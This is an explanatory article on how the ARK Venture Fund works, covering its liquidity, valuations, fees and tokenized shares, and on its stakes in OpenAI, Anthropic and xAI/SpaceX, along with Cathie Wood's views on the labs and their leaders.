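# Cathie Wood and the ARK Venture Fund's Investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

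## How the ARK Venture Fund works

Cathie Wood is an American fund manager who founded ARK Investment Management (known as ARK Invest, or ARK) and is its chief executive and chief investment officer. ARK buys shares in companies that it expects to profit from "disruptive innovation", its phrase for new technology that could change the way the world works. Its largest product is the ARK Innovation ETF (ARKK), an exchange-traded fund, whose shares trade on a stock exchange all day. The Defiant, a news site on crypto finance, gave its size as $6.55 billion in 2026. ARK launched the smaller ARK Venture Fund in September 2022. Unusually, it keeps about 80% of its money in private companies, whose shares have no public market, and accepts investors with as little as $500. Brett Winton, ARK's chief futurist, is a member of the investment committee.

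The fund has invested in three frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and was still private on 30 September 2026, the date of the holdings in ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund Portfolio*. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, makes the Claude models and went public in November 2026. International Business Times' *Cathie Wood Buys Nearly 1 Million Anthropic Shares On IPO Day* (2026) covers ARK's part in the debut. xAI is Elon Musk's AI company. The rocket maker SpaceX agreed to buy it in February 2026 and went public four months later.

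### Buying in and getting out

US securities rules reserve most private share offerings for "accredited" investors, roughly people with high incomes or more than a million dollars besides their home. According to ARK Invest's sales page, *ARK Venture Fund*, 18% of Americans can invest in private companies. A fund registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, can get around this restriction by buying private shares and selling shares in itself to the public. ARK does not require accreditation. Self-directed investors can invest $500 through the SoFi or Titan app, using an ordinary or retirement account.

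The ARK Venture Fund is an interval fund, which means it takes new money continuously but buys back only a limited part of its shares at set intervals. Every business day, usually at 4 pm New York time, the fund calculates its net asset value per share by subtracting what it owes from the value of what it owns and dividing by the number of shares. A new investor pays that price, plus any sales charge, and the fund issues new shares, so the money goes into the portfolio and not to a departing investor.

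Leaving is slower, because the fund offers to buy back shares only once a quarter. It offers to buy about 5% of its shares at net asset value, the minimum under the SEC's rule for interval funds. It pays all requests in full if they total less than that, but can reduce them all by the same proportion if they total more. If holders ask to redeem 10% of the fund and the offer is 5%, each can sell about half of what they asked to. Someone who wants to sell 100 shares would sell 50 and have to apply again three months later. If requests were twice the offer every quarter, that person would still hold about six shares after a year, and the price may have changed a lot by then.

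According to ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund 1st Quarter 2026 Update* (2026), redemption requests in the first quarter of 2026 came to $12.3 million, or 1.7% of the fund, about a third of what a 5% offer would have covered. The quarter was an easy test, though, because holders had little reason to sell. The fund's Class D shares gained 5.29% while the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 4.33%.

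ARK prepares for each redemption deadline three to four weeks ahead. It builds up cash of as much as 5% of the fund, sets money aside for private deals it expects to close soon, and keeps the rest in public shares, so that it doesn't have to sell those shares in a hurry. About 80% of the fund is in private companies. The fund can readily turn the remaining fifth into cash, and new money from investors adds to it. Without new money, four quarters of redemptions at the full 5% would, at constant prices, pay out about 18.5% of the original fund and leave the portfolio almost entirely in private shares. The fund could then borrow, sell private holdings for whatever they fetched, or hope that some of its companies went public. Such listings bring real relief in a year like 2026, when SpaceX and several smaller holdings went public.

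### What a private share is worth

The fund can invest in a private company in two ways. It can own shares directly, which puts it on the company's register of shareholders (the "cap table"). Or it can buy part of a special purpose vehicle, a company set up only to hold shares in another company. The fund then depends on the vehicle's manager, who may charge separate fees. ARK Invest advertises "direct to cap table positions" in only "some" of the most sought-after private companies, so the fund may hold others through vehicles.

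Private holdings have no closing price, so ARK estimates what each would sell for, overseen by the fund's trustees. It bases this estimate, called a fair value, mostly on the prices of recent transactions. If the fund paid $100 a share and new investors later pay $150 in a funding round, ARK has good reason to move its estimate towards $150, with adjustments if the new shares carry better rights. Accountants class such estimates as Level 3, the category that relies least on observable market prices. On 31 January 2026, about $445 million of the fund's $558 million in investments, or 80%, was in Level 3.

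Replit, which makes AI tools for programmers, and SpaceX contributed more to the fund's return in the first quarter of 2026 than any other holding, both through what ARK Invest calls "valuation step-ups". A new funding round triggered Replit's step-up. ARK attributes SpaceX's to the merger with xAI, firm prices in private share sales and growing anticipation of a stock market listing. A funding round gives ARK a fairly clear price, so valuing SpaceX without one took more judgement. SpaceX's later listing replaced ARK's estimate with a market price.

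On its sales page, ARK Invest promises investors entry "at the true underlying value of the portfolio", without premiums or discounts. A footnote adds that ARK values private companies internally and that other owners of the same shares may arrive at different figures. The footnote is important because four-fifths of the portfolio is valued by ARK's own estimates, and investors transact at those estimates every day.

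The effect of an error in valuing the fund's holdings depends on its direction. If the fund values its holdings at $100 million but they would really fetch $90 million, holders who redeem 5% of the shares receive $5 million, leaving $85 million to back the other 95%. The remaining holders lose about half a percent of the real value of their shares to those who redeemed. The redemption limit keeps this loss small, but no such limit applies to money coming in. In the first quarter of 2026, the fund took in net new money equal to 42% of its size at the start of the year. If a fund valued at $100 million but really worth $110 million took in $42 million, the new investors would own nearly 30% of a fund worth $152 million. Their stake would be worth about $45 million, a gain of about $3 million at the expense of existing holders. For a fund growing this fast in a rising market, estimates that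 lag behind the market are probably a bigger risk to existing holders than estimates that run ahead of it.

### Fees

ARK charges a yearly management fee of 2.75% of the fund's assets and caps expenses at 2.90%. The cap leaves 0.15 percentage points for other expenses such as audits, lawyers and custody, and ARK covers any excess. Some investors pay more than 2.90% because share classes have different distribution and service charges. For Class S, which investors buy through financial advisers, ARK gives a yearly cost of 3.60% after waivers and 4.19% before them, as of the prospectus of 28 October 2025. The waivers have no end date, but the trustees can end them on 60 days' notice.

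These charges are high compared with those of an ordinary share fund, which tends to cost below 1% a year even when actively managed. ARK prefers to compare them with venture capital. A typical venture fund takes about 2% a year plus 20% of the profits, while ARK takes no share of the profits. If $10,000 grows by 20% in a year, the typical venture fund would collect $200 plus a fifth of the remaining $1,800 gain, or $560 in all, while ARK's 2.90% charge would come to about $290. In a flat year, the venture fund would collect $200 and ARK $290. The two would charge the same at a gain of 6.5%.

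ARK's claim holds in good years, which are the years people buy venture funds for. I am less convinced that a conventional venture fund is the right comparison for someone with $500, who could never have bought into one. That investor also pays the same 2.75% on the fifth of the portfolio held in public companies such as Nvidia and Alphabet.

The fee also depends on ARK's own estimates of what the fund's private holdings are worth. On the $557.6 million the fund held on 31 January 2026, 2.75% comes to about $15.3 million a year, before whatever ARK gives back under the cap. If ARK marks up a private holding by $100 million, the yearly fee rises by $2.75 million, even though the markup brings in no cash.

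### Growth, and the shares on a blockchain

Most of the recent growth in that base has come from new money. The fund had $54 million in April 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 it grew from $491 million to $711 million, and ARK Invest attributes $207 million of that increase to net inflows. By 15 May, shares held by outside investors were worth about $912.6 million, according to The Defiant's account of ARK's filings, and in June the fund reached about $1 billion. The newest figure is approximately $1.3 billion in September 2026, which Thompson (2026), in *ARK Brings $1.3B Venture Fund Onchain Through Securitize*, takes from the crypto news site The Block. At that size, the 2.75% fee comes to nearly $36 million a year.

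As the fund grew, ARK sought to loosen the rules on transferring its shares. In November 2025 the SEC had issued an order allowing the fund to offer several share classes. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a central condition of that order was that no exchange would list the shares, and ARK had told the regulator that it expected no secondary market (trading between investors) to develop. In May 2026 ARK asked to change this. The SEC's public notice of the request, *ARK Venture Fund and ARK Investment Management LLC* (2026), describes two new classes. Investors could trade one on a stock exchange. The other would consist of tokens, which are digital records of ownership on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly). Holders could trade the tokens on regulated electronic platforms or transfer them directly between digital wallets that the fund has approved. The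 SEC issued the requested order on 21 September.

Three days later ARK and Securitize, a company that turns conventional securities into tokens, announced that eligible investors could hold the fund on the Ethereum blockchain. *ARK Invest CEO Democratizes Access to OpenAI and Anthropic Through Blockchain Fund* (Lange, 2026) quotes Wood's statement that this was "a natural extension of our mission to democratize access" to disruptive innovation. Lange's main objection is that the fund's shares still had no market after the move to a blockchain, so a holder who wanted to sell might be unable to. Thompson makes much the same point, that securities rules, eligibility checks and a shortage of approved counterparties can keep a token on Ethereum from being transferred.

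The objection is sound with respect to the announcement. ARK warns investors not to expect to sell except through the quarterly repurchases, and token holders can't sell any more than other investors in those, because all share classes are covered by the same offer under the terms in the SEC's notice. But the September order does make another way to sell legally possible. If a market forms, someone who cannot wait for the next quarter could sell tokens to another investor, at whatever price that investor will pay.

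That price could be above or below net asset value, and ARK has to warn buyers and sellers of this. The warning is awkward for the fund because its sales page criticizes exchange-listed rivals for their floating prices, which ARK Invest attributes to sentiment. Quarterly repurchases give a limited number of sellers a fair price, if ARK's estimates are right, while an exchange gives anyone a price immediately, though it may be a poor one in a panic.

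ARK also invested in the supplier, Securitize, in October 2025, and the Venture Fund still listed the company among its holdings at the end of September 2026, after Securitize went public in July. Lange notes that ARK disclosed the conflict. The fund's investors therefore own part of the firm that ARK chose to put their shares on a blockchain, and they gain a little if that firm does well, even if the tokens never make their shares easier to sell.

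## The stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI made up 11.4% of the ARK Venture Fund's net assets on 31 January 2026, according to the fund's half-year report. Its shares in the three companies had cost $26 million, and ARK estimated that they were worth $63.6 million.

| Lab | Purchases | Cost | Value | Value as a multiple of cost | Share of net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
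| Anthropic | One lot | $1.05 million | $13.8 million | 13 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI | Three lots | $8.0 million | $15.8 million | 2 | 2.8% |
| xAI | Three lots | $17.0 million | $34.0 million | 2 | 6.1% |

xAI brought the largest gain in dollars, $17 million. Anthropic brought $12.8 million on an outlay one-sixteenth the size.

### Anthropic, bought in 2023

The fund bought its Anthropic shares on 31 March 2023, when the fund was six months old. ARK Venture Fund's *Schedule of Investments* (2023) lists Tesla shares worth $780,801, or 5.3% of the fund, at 30 April that year. The whole fund was therefore worth a little under $15 million, with more than half of it in listed companies and about 7% of it, $1.05 million, in Anthropic.

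By January 2026 the Anthropic stake was worth 13 times its cost, but it had fallen to 2.5% of the fund. The fund had grown almost fortyfold over the same period, largely with new money, and ARK had not bought Anthropic shares nearly as fast. If ARK had kept Anthropic at 7% of the fund, the holding would have been worth about $39 million.

Most of the thirteenfold gain went to the few people who owned the fund early. Anyone who bought shares in January 2026 paid a price that already included that gain.

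### OpenAI, and the missing $250 million

ARK announced its OpenAI stake in April 2024. The fund held the stake through a special purpose vehicle and reported that it made up about 4% of the portfolio. The fund had $54 million that month, so the stake was worth roughly $2 million.

The half-year report gives a different date for the vehicle, July 2024. ARK had already published a weight for the holding by then, so the July date probably refers to a later step, such as a transfer into another vehicle. The discrepancy does not affect the cost or the value, but it means that dates in the fund's accounts do not reliably show when the fund first invested.

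In October 2024, press accounts said ARK was committing $250 million to OpenAI's new funding round, but the fund's books show roughly $2 million. The fund was much too small to supply the full amount. ARK Venture Fund's *Schedule of Investments* (2024) for 31 October puts its Tesla shares at $330,801, or 0.5% of the fund, which implies, allowing for rounding, that the fund was worth between $60 million and $74 million.

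The $250 million reported in the press must therefore refer to ARK as a firm. ARK Invest tells investors that the same team runs products outside the US, which invest alongside the Venture Fund in proportion to their size. If ARK did invest $250 million, nearly all of it came from other clients, and the Venture Fund's investors had less than 1% of the deal.

### From Twitter to SpaceX

The largest of the three xAI lots is dated 28 October 2022, before Musk founded xAI in 2023. The lot almost certainly began as Twitter shares. Musk completed his purchase of Twitter on 27 October 2022, and xAI took over the social network, by then renamed X, in an exchange of shares in March 2025. A fund that receives new shares in such an exchange can keep the original purchase date.

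ARK probably did not buy all of it that day, though. The three lots cost $17.0 million in total, so the largest must have cost at least $5.7 million, more than a third of everything the fund owned six months later. ARK is unlikely to have put that much of a month-old fund into one company. More likely, it started with a smaller Twitter holding, and the accounts list later purchases under the first date.

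In May 2024, ARK announced a stake in xAI of about 2% of the fund, or around $1 million. It bought more in the last quarter of 2025, when the fund took in $120 million of net new money, according to ARK Invest's *ARK Venture Fund 4th Quarter 2025 Update* (2026). xAI was among the three holdings that contributed most to the fund's return that quarter, after new investors paid higher prices for its shares.

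The $34.0 million valuation of the xAI stake dates from 31 January, two days before SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI. KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) gives the price as $250 billion. Shareholders of xAI received SpaceX shares. KraneShares' *Artificial Intelligence ETFs* (2026) describes this conversion for another fund that had invested in xAI in 2025. ARK now counts its xAI purchases as part of its history with SpaceX.

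SpaceX listed on the Nasdaq on 12 June 2026 at a valuation of about $1.75 trillion, according to ARK Invest's *Space Race* (2026). In less than four years, and without the fund having to sell, its stake in a social network had become a stake in an AI lab and then in a listed rocket company. The fund also held SpaceX shares it had bought directly. Since the conversion, the xAI stake has had no separate price, and its value depends on rockets and satellite internet as well as AI.

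The fund's SpaceX stake also depends a little on Anthropic. ARK lists a deal in which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, for computing. The fund has stakes in both companies, so it could lose on both if Anthropic's growth faltered.

### Purchases and price rises in 2026

The labs' weights in the fund rose sharply in the months after the January report. The figures for 31 May come from AllMind, a financial news service. ARK's portfolio page for 30 September gives only the order of the holdings.

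| Holding | 31 January | Spring | 31 May | Rank on 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.8% | about 11% | 8.48% | 4th |
| Anthropic | 2.5% | about 4% | 6.40% | 5th |
| SpaceX | 6.1% (xAI only) | – | 11.38% | 1st |

Most of the rise in the OpenAI stake came from purchases. OpenAI made up 11% of the fund's $711 million on 31 March, or about $78 million, five times the January value. Even if ARK had doubled its valuation of the shares it already held, they would have been worth only $32 million, and the fund would have had to buy the other $46 million. ARK Invest lists OpenAI among the positions it increased that quarter, and the quarter's inflows easily covered the cost.

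OpenAI's share of the fund later fell to 8.48% because the fund grew and new investors' money went into other holdings. The fall does not mean that ARK sold, since the fund had grown to between $900 million and $1 billion by the end of May and its OpenAI stake was still worth around $80 million.

ARK did not name Anthropic among its first-quarter additions, yet the stake doubled between January and March to about $28 million, or 4% of the fund, probably because the estimated value per share rose. By the end of May it had doubled again, to around $60 million. ARK may have bought some shares in April or May, but Anthropic's price was rising fast enough to account for much of the increase. At the end of June, PitchBook (2026), a private-markets data company, gave Anthropic's last known valuation as $965 billion.

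In her October letter, published in ARK Invest Europe's *Quarterly Thematic Update* (2026), Wood put Anthropic's annualized revenue at $9 billion in December 2025 and $65 billion in July 2026.

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX together made up just over 26% of the fund on 31 May. Morningstar's *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic* lists the ARK Venture Fund as one of three closed-end funds with the largest weightings in all three companies. The 26% figure overstates the fund's bet on AI labs because much of SpaceX's value comes from its other businesses. Starlink, the satellite internet service, was the main driver of ARK's valuation of SpaceX in the spring.

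By September two other private companies had moved ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic in the portfolio: Ayar Labs, which makes optical connections for AI chips, and Kalshi, an exchange where people trade on the outcomes of events.

### The exchange-traded funds buy in

Until 2026, Americans could invest in OpenAI through ARK only by buying the Venture Fund. On 31 March 2026, ARK's exchange-traded funds bought about $240 million of OpenAI shares at a price that valued the company at $852 billion. The purchase was about three times the size of the Venture Fund's holding, so most of the OpenAI exposure in ARK's US funds now belonged to investors in the exchange-traded funds, who perhaps hadn't thought of them as a way to invest in private companies.

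Such funds can hold few private shares, because US rules allow them to put no more than 15% of their assets into investments they cannot sell quickly. Like the Venture Fund, they also have to estimate what the shares are worth. At the end of June, PitchBook still listed OpenAI's last known valuation as $852 billion. PitchBook's own estimate was $905 billion, which would mean a gain of about 6% on the OpenAI shares held by ARK's funds, but no new funding round had confirmed it.

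The ETFs could buy SpaceX shares on the open market. They bought nearly 3.3 million on the day of the listing, a stake worth more than $500 million, according to Malwa's *Ark Invest buys $500 million in SpaceX shares on IPO day*. ARK raised about $280 million of this by selling shares in 13 other companies. The offer price was $135, and the shares closed at $160.95 on the first day. The price later fell below $135, and Wood said in August that ARK had bought more while the price was weak to bring the holding up to its target size, according to ARK Invest's *August 2026 mARKet Update Summary* (2026).

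A listing of OpenAI would give ARK's funds a market price for those shares as well. In the second quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed paperwork to list. PitchBook put the chance of a listing within a year at 89% for OpenAI and 77% for Anthropic. Both then slowed down, and a late September headline in Fortune (2026) began "OpenAI punted. Anthropic stalled." OpenAI was still private at the end of that month, while Anthropic listed in November.

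Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and ARK's ETFs bought 934,968 of them that day. The Associated Press (2026), in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, gives the offer price as $83 and the first day's rise as 17%. ARK's shares were worth about $78 million at the offer price and $91 million at the close, about a sixth of what ARK had spent on SpaceX shares on their first day of trading.

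ARK later bought more Anthropic shares and sold some of its Nvidia shares. Investors who bought Anthropic at the first day's close soon had a loss, because the price fell below $83 within a week, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December the price was about 45% above the offer price, according to a later Fortune article on OpenAI's revenue growth. At that price, ARK's first-day purchase alone was worth roughly $113 million.

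Wood spoke of a "wall of worry" around the debut. The phrase comes from a stock market saying that prices rise while investors are worried and the danger comes when nobody is. ARK often uses it. The firm did so in an unsigned text in April, and in her October letter Wood applied it to inflation, interest rates, deficits, tariffs, wars and upheaval in technology, comparing the mood with that of the 1980s and 1990s. It is an argument for owning shares in general and would have applied equally to anything else ARK might have bought that week.

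The value of the Venture Fund's 2023 purchase after the listing depends on how many listed shares the private shares were converted into. Without that number, any estimate based on the original $1.05 million would be a guess.

The listing also affects the Venture Fund and the ETFs differently. The ETFs can buy freely once a company is public, but the Venture Fund has an 80% target for private companies. Wood said in August that when one of them lists, the natural tendency is to reduce the position and move the money into companies that are still private, though ARK can keep a newly listed company if its conviction is high. SpaceX was still the fund's largest holding on 30 September, more than three months after its listing. Lock-up agreements, which usually stop early shareholders from selling for some months, may be part of the reason.

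Anthropic makes the limit harder for ARK to stay within. At their May weights, SpaceX and Anthropic would together make up nearly 18% of the fund, leaving about 2% for its two dozen other public holdings, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Tesla. ARK can sell some of these shares or, as long as new money keeps coming in, invest that money in private companies until the listed ones are a smaller part of the fund.

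## What Wood and ARK say about the labs, Altman and Musk

ARK says it owns OpenAI for its technical progress, Anthropic for the trust of its business customers, and xAI for its cheap computing. Most of the texts giving these reasons are unsigned, though Brett Winton spoke for the firm when it bought into OpenAI. Wood has talked far more about Elon Musk than about the head of either other lab.

### The case for each lab

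In April 2024 ARK told clients that OpenAI was "at the forefront of a Cambrian explosion in artificial intelligence capability", a reference to the period more than 500 million years ago when most major groups of animals first appeared in the fossil record. *Tesla bull Cathie Wood's $54 million Ark Venture Fund* (Ludlow and Lee, 2024) quotes the email and Winton's plainer explanation that foundation models had improved "quicker than even we had anticipated". OpenAI had recently shown Sora, which turns text into video, and ARK "wanted the exposure".

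That reason to own an AI lab would apply equally well to Anthropic or Google. ARK Invest is more specific on its September 2026 portfolio page, where it stresses OpenAI's routes to customers, which a rival could lack even if its models were as good. These routes include ChatGPT, which ARK calls the fastest-growing consumer application in history; a paid service for developers; and Microsoft, which builds OpenAI's models into its own products.

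ARK bases its case for Anthropic on the company's work on alignment, which means making models behave as intended. ARK expects some companies to train their own models and others to combine their own with models from outside suppliers. In its view, Anthropic's alignment research "positions it for success as a third-party model provider". Its example is Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles.

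ARK presents safety work as a commercial strength. A bank that offers its customers a chatbot is responsible for what the chatbot tells them and can't easily check how the supplier trained the model, so it may well pay more for a model that resists abuse. But this is no reason for an investor to value safety work that customers never notice, or that delays a profitable product. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about sevenfold between December 2025 and July 2026, by Wood's figures, but that doesn't show that customers were paying for safety. Many may simply have wanted a model that writes good code.

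Since SpaceX absorbed xAI, ARK's case for the lab has been mostly about computing. In its April 2026 update, ARK Invest called access to abundant, cheap power one of the most important limits on AI. SpaceX might escape that limit by putting solar-powered data centers in orbit. The plan depends on Starship, the large rocket SpaceX is developing. ARK believes that if Starship becomes fully reusable and brings launch costs below $100 per kilogram, orbital data centers could compete with those on Earth and might be about 25% cheaper.

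At $100 per kilogram, launching a tonne of equipment costs $100,000, which is small compared with the price of a tonne of AI hardware. But SpaceX's list prices for its older rockets work out at well over $1,000 per kilogram, or more than $1 million a tonne, and the solar panels and radiators have to be launched too. ARK did not show in the update how it arrived at 25%, and the difficulty of repairing anything in orbit could reduce or eliminate the saving. ARK did not yet include orbital data centers in its valuation of SpaceX.

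Wood made the same case in Morningstar's interview *Cathie Wood*, about two weeks after the merger. She said the frustration of building data centers on Earth had sent Musk "back to first principles", and that "there are no regulations in space", so he could build there much faster. She overstates the lack of regulation. An American operator still needs a launch licence and permission to use radio frequencies, although it avoids local planning boards and the wait for a grid connection.

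She also argued that AI is "a proprietary data project" that the companies with the most data and the most distinctive data will probably win, and that Musk has data sources nobody else has. This is a reason to think xAI could build better models than its rivals. Cheap computing, by contrast, is useful to anyone who rents it, as Anthropic did from xAI in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Takes xAI Colossus Compute, Shivon Zillis in OpenAI Trial* (2026) raised the question of whether Musk was moving into the data center rental business.

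In a video from about June 2026, which CEOInterviews' *Cathie Wood on AI infrastructure* transcribes, Wood estimated that the Colossus data centers had cost roughly $30 billion and that Anthropic's rent under the deal would return half of that in one year. She called this "mind-blowing" but warned that her figures were not exact. SpaceX must also use the rent to pay for electricity, staff and replacements for aging chips, so recovering the $30 billion would take longer than two years.

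### Wood on Musk

Wood called Elon Musk "the inventor of our age" on 4 March 2025, at a live recording of Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast. She added that he had surrounded himself with people "who want to work on the hardest projects in the world", and that neither his other companies nor his job in the Trump White House would distract him from Tesla. *Elon Musk is 'the inventor of our age'* (McKenna, 2025) reports that Tesla, the largest holding in the ARK Innovation ETF at 11%, had fallen 28% since the start of the year. It also reports that the fund had gained 2% in five years, while the S&P 500 had nearly doubled.

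Wood supported Musk well before he founded xAI. In August 2018, when he was considering taking Tesla private at $420 a share, she published an open letter asking him not to. She thought Tesla was worth far more than that and wanted ordinary shareholders to be able to stay invested.

She is more sceptical about his dates. She told Morningstar that Musk "genuinely thought" he would have robotaxis by 2018 or 2019, and that ARK had also been "too aggressive" about them. On orbital computing, she expects him to have fewer gigawatts in space by the end of the decade than he predicts, but still a meaningful amount. In both cases she accepts his goal but allows him more time to reach it. This approach was profitable with Tesla for much of its history, but it makes Musk's forecasts hard to refute, because a missed date counts only as a delay.

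In the same interview, Wood said she thought a possible merger of Tesla and SpaceX was some years off. In late September 2026 she told the Moonshots Live conference that the two could form a generational company, according to the summary in CEOInterviews' *Cathie Wood*. ARK's clients own both. At the end of that month the Venture Fund also held Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, and his tunnel-digging company, The Boring Company, which brought the number of Musk companies it held to four.

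### Altman and OpenAI's governance

Wood seems to have said very little in public about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed him on 17 November 2023 and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. ARK discussed the dismissal on its podcast while the dispute was still going on (ARK Invest, *OpenAI and SpaceX*, 2023). The speakers were Winton and his colleagues Sam Korus and Nick Grous.

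At the time of the affair, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business. The board's duty was to a charitable mission, and investors could not replace its members. Ludlow and Lee report that when ARK announced its stake five months later, Winton said the firm knew of the risk in this structure but that most technology platforms carry some risk.

The answer was weak. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta is also a governance risk, but he owns a great deal of Meta stock and loses money when other shareholders do. OpenAI's directors had no such stake, and they had just removed its chief executive without consulting its investors. ARK's protection was that OpenAI made up only about 4% of a small fund.

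Part of the problem eased in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control, but investors now held conventional shares. ARK's exchange-traded funds made their much larger purchase five months later. The timing is consistent with ARK finding the new structure easier to invest in, but the purchase also coincided with a funding round, and Wood does not appear to have commented on the restructuring.

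Wood is also not known to have taken a side in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company, accuses Altman of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case was at trial in May 2026, and one of the witnesses was Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who has long worked at Neuralink, which is also in ARK's portfolio. Wood has good reason to keep quiet because she has invested clients' money on both sides, so her silence is poor evidence of what she thinks of Altman.

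### Amodei and Anthropic's safety positions

Wood has praised Anthropic for its product and sales. In March 2026 she called Claude a "True PC" moment, comparing it to the arrival of the personal computer. According to Asianet Newsable's *Cathie Wood Calls Anthropic's Claude AI A 'True PC Moment'* (2026), she said Claude had easily automated internal finance work that would have taken months to develop. Anthropic was under growing scrutiny from the Pentagon at the time, and Claude had just passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's US store. At Moonshots Live in September, she cited Anthropic's revenue as evidence that demand for computing is real and that the AI boom differs from the dot-com bubble.

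None of this concerns Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, or his views on safety. On the day of the listing, Amodei said that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and would not give way to business or political pressure on safety, according to CEOInterviews' *The making of Anthropic*. Wood's "wall of worry" remark, reported in Dina's (2026) *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, was about the mood of the market.

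Amodei's promise is awkward for ARK's thesis because pacing deployment can mean holding back a model that customers would pay for, which costs Anthropic revenue. ARK's shareholders might still gain if caution prevented a disaster or kept regulators friendly, but ARK has not made that argument in its published case for Anthropic. Wood bought the shares even though Amodei also wants more regulation of AI, as he said in a television interview covered by Fortune (2025).

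She came closer to a safety question in about August 2026, when she endorsed a letter on the security of Bitcoin. According to the brokerage Webull, she said the people who protect Bitcoin should have access to the "most powerful AI models" because AI could become a "powerful defensive technology". Labs keep some of their strongest models from general release, partly because attackers could use them.

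### Owning rivals

The leaders of these companies have quarreled as well as competed. Musk took Altman's company to court, and Amodei has cited distrust and dishonesty as reasons he left OpenAI before founding Anthropic, according to CEOInterviews' *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). An investor in all three can lose from such quarrels, because a judgment against OpenAI, for instance, would reduce the value of one of ARK's stakes without necessarily raising the value of another.

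ARK's case for holding several labs is that nobody knows which will win. In September 2025, Wood told Bloomberg that the serious contenders had shrunk to a "big four" of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google's Gemini. *Cathie Wood says the AI race has already shrunk* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that she thinks they regularly leapfrog one another and that only two might remain. According to the fuller quotation in SlashGear's *CEO Says AI Boom's 'Big Four' Companies Could Soon Shrink To Two*, she could not tell whether to expect "a four-horse race, or a two-horse race". ARK made a similar point in an unsigned post the following March, writing that "every company won't survive" (quoted in Kollmann, 2026, *Cathie Wood's ARK Warns Of AI Hunger Games*). The Venture Fund also holds Alphabet, Google's parent, so it is invested in all four.

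Buying stakes in several labs works well for an early investor. If an investor puts equal sums into four labs and one rises thirteenfold, as the fund's Anthropic stake had by January 2026, that stake alone returns more than three times the total outlay, even if the other three become worthless. Such a gain is harder for a late buyer to get, because a thirteenfold rise from the price that ARK's exchange-traded funds paid for OpenAI would value the company at about $11 trillion. If two of the four labs failed, the other two would have to double on average for the investor to break even.

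ARK can own stakes in rival labs partly because it doesn't take seats on their boards. TBPN Digest's *Cathie Wood* (2026) describes ARK's venture fund as explicitly avoiding board seats. A director of OpenAI could hardly also sit on Anthropic's board, since US antitrust law restricts such overlaps and each company would worry about its secrets. Without board seats, though, ARK could do little except complain or sell if it disliked how a lab handled safety or treated its investors.

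The holdings show no steady preference among the labs. By January 2026, xAI accounted for about two-thirds of what the Venture Fund had paid for its stakes in the three. But some of that money probably started out in Twitter, so it is better evidence of faith in Musk than in his AI models. In the spring, ARK put far more new money into OpenAI. In November it was buying Anthropic, and *Alles für das KI-Invest* (2026) reports that within a week of the listing, ARK sold shares in its own Bitcoin fund to buy more. It did so even though Wood is one of Bitcoin's most prominent supporters.

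Ehsan (2026), in *Cathie Wood Sold Nvidia and Bought $78 Million of Anthropic at IPO*, infers a different preference from the first day's trades, for companies that sell AI over chipmakers. The amounts are too small to support this. ARK's robotics fund sold about $5 million of Nvidia that day. The ARK Innovation ETF bought 556,777 Anthropic shares, according to International Business Times, worth about $54 million at the close. Its latest holdings file still listed about $378 million of Nvidia shares, seven times as much.

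The availability of shares explains much of the pattern in ARK's holdings. ARK can buy private shares only when a lab raises money or an existing owner sells, and the weights then change with each new price. In April 2024, Anthropic was a slightly larger part of the Venture Fund than OpenAI. Two years later it was much smaller than OpenAI, but by the end of May 2026 it had closed much of the gap. ARK's attachment to Musk's companies has been steadier and extends well beyond AI.

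Spreading money across the labs also gives little protection if investors turn against AI as a whole. On 20 November 2026, the day after their debut, Anthropic's shares fell more than 10% before the New York market opened. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, fell 14.5% in Tokyo the same day, Dina reports.

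## ARK's forecasts, Wood's opposition to regulation and her financial interest

ARK based its investment in OpenAI on a forecast. In April 2024, Winton told Bloomberg that "foundation model-type companies" would have a total market value of $16 trillion by 2030, as Ludlow and Lee report. OpenAI had recently let some employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, so he was predicting enormous growth.

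### How close the labs are to $16 trillion

Much of that growth has already happened. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round valued the company at $852 billion, ten times the 2024 figure. The round raised a total of $122 billion, according to Morningstar's *Retail Investors Gain Pre-IPO Access to OpenAI via ARK ETFs*. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press. Its share price on 4 December implies a value of about $2.2 trillion.

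Winton did not say which companies he meant, and the result depends heavily on which ones are used. The table uses OpenAI's valuation in March, xAI's in the February merger, SpaceX's at its listing and the roughly $4 trillion that Alphabet reached in January 2026. The last column assumes the forecast runs to the end of 2030.

| Companies counted | Value | Share of $16 trillion | Yearly growth still needed |
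|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | $3.3 trillion | 20% | nearly 50% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, all of SpaceX | $4.8 trillion | 30% | 35% |
| The same plus Alphabet | $8.8 trillion | 55% | 16% |

Alphabet could be counted, since Wood's "big four" includes Google, but most of its profit comes from advertising, and much of SpaceX's value similarly comes from satellites. A broad count also makes the forecast much less bold, because Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta all train large models and together were already worth more than $6 trillion when Winton spoke. The narrow count is what mattered to someone deciding whether to buy OpenAI, and by that count the labs still have to grow almost fivefold.

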